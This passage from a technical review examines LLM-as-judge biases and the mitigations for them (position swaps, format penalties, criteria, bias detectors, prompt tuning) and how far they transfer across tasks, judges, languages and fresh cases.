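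| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | −1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +3.5 | +1.0 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | −4.0 | 0.0 | +13.0 | +9.0 | +4.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | −11.1 | −1.5 | +3.0 | −9.6 | −8.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5% | −6.5 | −8.0 | +4.0 | −10.5 | −13.0 | −2.5 |

The position swap had raised every judge's agreement on MT-Bench, but here it lowered it for all of them, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

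The tie rule explains the reversal. Some of the ties that the swap added on MT-Bench matched human labels, but every LLMBar pair has a winner, so every tie there is an error.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 80 of 100 such pairs. When it sees the pairs in the other order, it changes 8 of its right verdicts and 12 of its wrong ones. The swap turns all 20 into ties, which don't count as correct. The judge therefore loses 8 correct verdicts and gains none, so agreement falls from 80% to 72%.

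If each tie counted as half a point, the same verdicts would score 82%, which is the judge's average accuracy over the two orders. So the tie rule hurts when the judge has to name a winner, but it could help if ties go to a human reviewer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the rule as a remedy for position bias. Before adopting it, a team should find out how many pairs in its own data are real ties.

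Reasoning alone raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 13.0 points, but the combined set-up raised it by only 4.0, probably because its swap cancelled many of the correct verdicts that reasoning had produced. The combined gain is 5.0 points less than the sum of the separate gains, but this isn't clear evidence of an interaction, because with 200 pairs the 95% interval extends about nine points either way. Still, on data like this, Claude's best set-up in the table is reasoning without the swap.

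For the other four judges, the sum came within 2.5 points of the combined result. So the gains didn't transfer from MT-Bench, but adding them up still gave a fair prediction once Soumik had measured them again. Relying on the MT-Bench measurements would have been misleading for Llama, whose combined gain of 4.5 points there became a loss of 13.0.

Testing whether gains transfer to a new task requires labeling a sample from it and running the baseline, each mitigation alone and the full stack on that sample. The sample should include both ordinary and difficult cases. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) covers a judge that checks database queries written by a language model. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.42 on 200 random questions but 0.04 on 234 cases it had flagged.

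The second figure is low partly because of how the sample was chosen. If a judge gives almost the same verdict on every item, its agreement can't be much better than chance. But 148 of the flags were false, which is a real problem. With four other prompts, including one with step-by-step reasoning and one with an explicit rubric, gpt-4o-mini stayed well below the 0.72 that a Qwen model reached.

### Format bias by subject

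A single test set can contain subjects that need different corrections. The table breaks down Soumik's format bias scores, which are positive when a judge prefers markdown.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
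| Following instructions | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o preferred markdown for factual questions and prose for creative writing, although its overall score of 0.10 was close to neutral. Each figure comes from only ten questions, which the judge saw in both orders, so many of the figures could be off by 0.4 or more. Claude's gap between mathematics and creative writing is too large to attribute to chance.

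A fixed format penalty can't correct a bias that varies by subject. Suppose a judge adds 1.5 points for markdown in mathematics and nothing in creative writing. A penalty of 1.5 removes the bias in mathematics but creates an equally large bias against markdown in creative writing. A penalty of 0.75 leaves markdown answers scored 0.75 points too high in mathematics and 0.75 too low in creative writing. If the test set had equal numbers of markdown answers from the two subjects, the average bias would be zero and the penalty would seem to have removed the bias completely.

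Fitting a separate penalty for each subject avoids this, but it requires enough pairs in every subject. If the judge is meant to predict what readers like, it also requires human labels in every subject.

### Long answers and agent transcripts

Much of the evidence on combining mitigations comes from short texts. The RewardBench 2 examples average about 576 tokens, and Lail and Markham say they don't know how their techniques would work on long conversations or whole documents.

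The costs would certainly change. Eight ratings cost about five times as much as one on RewardBench 2, but they would cost only about 1.8 times as much if the input were ten times as long and the explanations stayed the same length. A position swap would still cost about twice as much as a single call.

Judges also assess agent transcripts, which record an AI agent's steps and tool calls during a task. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) proposes testing these judges by damaging a correct transcript in one of nine ways, such as changing a value passed to a tool or inserting a call to a nonexistent tool. A judge should prefer the original. One of the nine ways is to repeat steps so that the transcript is longer, which tests for a version of verbosity bias. KC has so far tried the general approach only on ordinary text.

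A judge that can inspect the agent's work directly may still follow a misleading cue. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database, and both judges confirmed that all 200 had arrived. One judge, which had received a false warning from an earlier screening, scored the run 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. A simple way to detect this effect is to judge the same transcript with and without the cue.

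### The same criteria with another judge

A judge can change without the team knowing. Soumik requested GPT-4o by a general name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. A mitigation therefore needs to be retested when the model changes, and an overall score may not be enough for that test.

The table shows the change in RewardBench 2 accuracy, in percentage points, when Lail and Markham added a sentence of criteria to judges that already averaged the results of eight calls.

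| Category | Items | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | +2.4 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Focus | 495 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Mathematics | 183 | +4.3 | +4.4 | −13.7 | −0.6 |
| Precise instructions | 159 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +6.7 | +3.7 |
| Safety | 441 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +3.9 | −0.4 |
| Overall | 1,753 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

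All four overall scores rose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, while GPT-5.4's rose from 74.9% to 79.2%. Mathematics makes up about a tenth of the benchmark, so the fall took 1.4 points off Sonnet's overall score, and the other categories together added 2.1.

With 183 items, GPT-5.4's rise is about 8 items and Sonnet's fall is about 25. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.4's two scores are about ±6 points each, so its rise could easily be chance. Lail and Markham give no category intervals for Claude, but treating the two runs as independent samples gives a fall of 13.7 ± 7.7 points. That fall is the largest of 20 changes, so it is probably an overestimate.

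However, the single-call results suggest the same thing. Criteria raised GPT-5.4's mathematics score by 12.0 points and lowered Sonnet's by 7.2. With both mitigations, Sonnet scored 75.3% in mathematics, the same as with neither.

Lail and Markham don't explain the difference. One possible cause is ties, because a judge that gives full marks to every solution that seems to meet the mathematics criterion would produce more of them. Comparing tie rates across categories would test this.

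To check whether gains transfer to a new judge, a team can repeat the comparison with that judge and look at every category. Leaving out the mathematics criterion would raise Sonnet's overall score to about 84.8%, but a team that noticed this in its test results would have to confirm the gain on new items.

Systems tuned with a judge need a similar check, because a real improvement should also raise scores from other judges. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained models with GPT-5.4 as the judge, then scored them with two other judges. The absolute scores changed, but the ranking of the training methods stayed the same. In legal question answering, *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned with lenient judges transferred better than prompts tuned with strict judges. The prompts tuned with strict judges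 tended to be too specific to particular cases.

### Other languages

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested nine prompting strategies with four open-weight judges in 27 languages, collecting more than a million scores on a 1-to-5 scale. The strategy alone accounted for 1.2% of the variation in scores, while the interaction between strategy and judge accounted for 5.6%, so a strategy's average effect was a poor guide to its effect on a particular judge.

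Translating the instructions into the language of the answer raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya's by 0.32. For Yoruba, Aya's average fell by 2.16. Most of the answers were human-written references, which ought to score well. But Gemma had given unusually low scores with the plain prompt, and other strategies raised them too, so part of its increase is due to its poor baseline.

Human ratings of machine translations involving African languages provide a better test. Translating the instructions from English raised Gemma's correlation with those ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. Native speakers checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad wording may explain part of Aya's drop.

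The judges also disagreed about which strategies gave higher scores. For translation, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.46 in high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) and 0.04 in low-resource ones. For summaries, the correlation was −0.30 even in high-resource languages. A team can't assume that the best prompt for one judge will suit another, even in English, French, German or Spanish.

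In KC's small test of a Qwen judge, each pair contained a reference answer and a damaged copy. The judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of English pairs but only 48% of Swahili ones. Swapping positions would therefore produce ties on at least 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili ones, and all these ties would be errors because the reference is always better. The judge also preferred a padded copy in 3 of 40 English verdicts and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. With ten reference answers per language, these differences are only suggestive.

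Testing in English can miss some biases. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's preference for machine-translated text is minimal in high-resource languages but much stronger in low-resource ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that only 33 of 650 papers mentioning LLM judges focused on such settings. It also found widespread reliance on a single judge.

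### Biases the mitigation wasn't built for

In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained the external detector that Yin and colleagues later compared with self-critique. The detector covers four biases: verbosity, position, bandwagon and sentiment (a preference for cheerful wording). To make training data, they added a biasing feature to a question and looked for judges whose verdicts went from right to wrong. A larger model then wrote analyses of the verdicts, and they trained the detector on about 1,670 of these analyses.

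The 8-billion-parameter version raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37.2 points on the verbosity test. Its correction for verbosity bias also transferred to a new subject. Its training examples of this bias were all in mathematics, but it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on factual questions from 71.2% to 79.6%.

However, the large gain in mathematics may not come from detecting bias. The correct answer in that test was always the shorter one, so a judge that always picked the shorter answer would score perfectly. With the detector, Llama 3.1-8B was right on 92.0% of these altered pairs, but it was right on both the altered pair and the original only 44.0% of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the original pairs, where both answers showed their working. The detector may have pushed the judge towards short answers or solved the problems itself. Neither would necessarily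 help with a different bias.

Yin and colleagues tested the detector on three biases that it hadn't seen in training. In each test, the wrong answer had the attractive feature: invented citations, confident wording or professional formatting.

| Bias | Judge | Plain | Detector | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
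| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Confident wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

The detector made results worse in five of the nine cases, left one unchanged and improved the three that involved invented citations. Self-critique improved all nine. The detector's losses were small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and some may be noise. Its average change was a gain of 1.2 points, so reporting only the average would have hidden the losses.

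The comparison gives self-critique an advantage because its prompt named the bias being tested. A general version asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict. It did slightly better than the specific version on position and sentiment, and the paper concludes that it is nearly as effective. It was less accurate on invented citations (80.8% against 84.4%) and verbosity (94.8% against 98.6%). On formatting, it scored 97.4%, slightly below the plain prompt. Yin and colleagues also expect a detector retrained on the new biases to do better.

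A mitigation may depend on whether the judge can recognise the bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses a judge's assessment of bias to adjust how another model learns from preference data. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by more than 80 points. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the model improved by at most one point. Training on one dataset also improved accuracy in another dataset that tests anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. But accuracy rose only from 37.7% to 44.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

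A team can check whether a mitigation transfers to new biases by leaving one bias out during development and then testing on it. The test should include some pairs in which the better answer has the suspicious feature, as with the cited answers in TraceJudgeBench.

### From tuning examples to fresh cases

Tuning a judge's prompt on a few labelled examples can produce a prompt that works mainly on those examples. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a judge that scores the quality of code repositories from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 repositories, the judge matched the human score on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it matched only 51.9% of the labels on the full suite of 54.

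If the full suite includes the 15 tuning cases, the judge matched the labels on 12 of those (80%) and on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting is a likely cause of the drop, but the source of the labels also changed. Engineers scored only 15 of the repositories, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The 80% figure was also imprecise because it came from only 15 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 93%.

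Further changes to the prompt made little difference on the full suite. The first version matched 46.3% of the labels, and four rounds of changes to its content left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to give its reasons before the score. Wahi treats this as the one change that worked, but it matched the labels on only three more repositories than the first version.

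The usual check is to set some labelled cases aside before tuning starts. In Wahi's system, the models that write and review new prompts have no access to these cases, and the coordinating agent records only the overall score on them. In one contract-review task, tuning the reviewing agent's prompt raised its pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers it good evidence that the improvement generalises. On the smaller suites, which had four to eight held-out cases, one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points.

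Held-out cases should also come from new questions or repositories, because new answers to the same questions may share the features the prompt has overfitted to. If a team uses the held-out score to choose among many prompts, it needs another fresh set to evaluate the chosen prompt, as it does for a chosen combination of mitigations.
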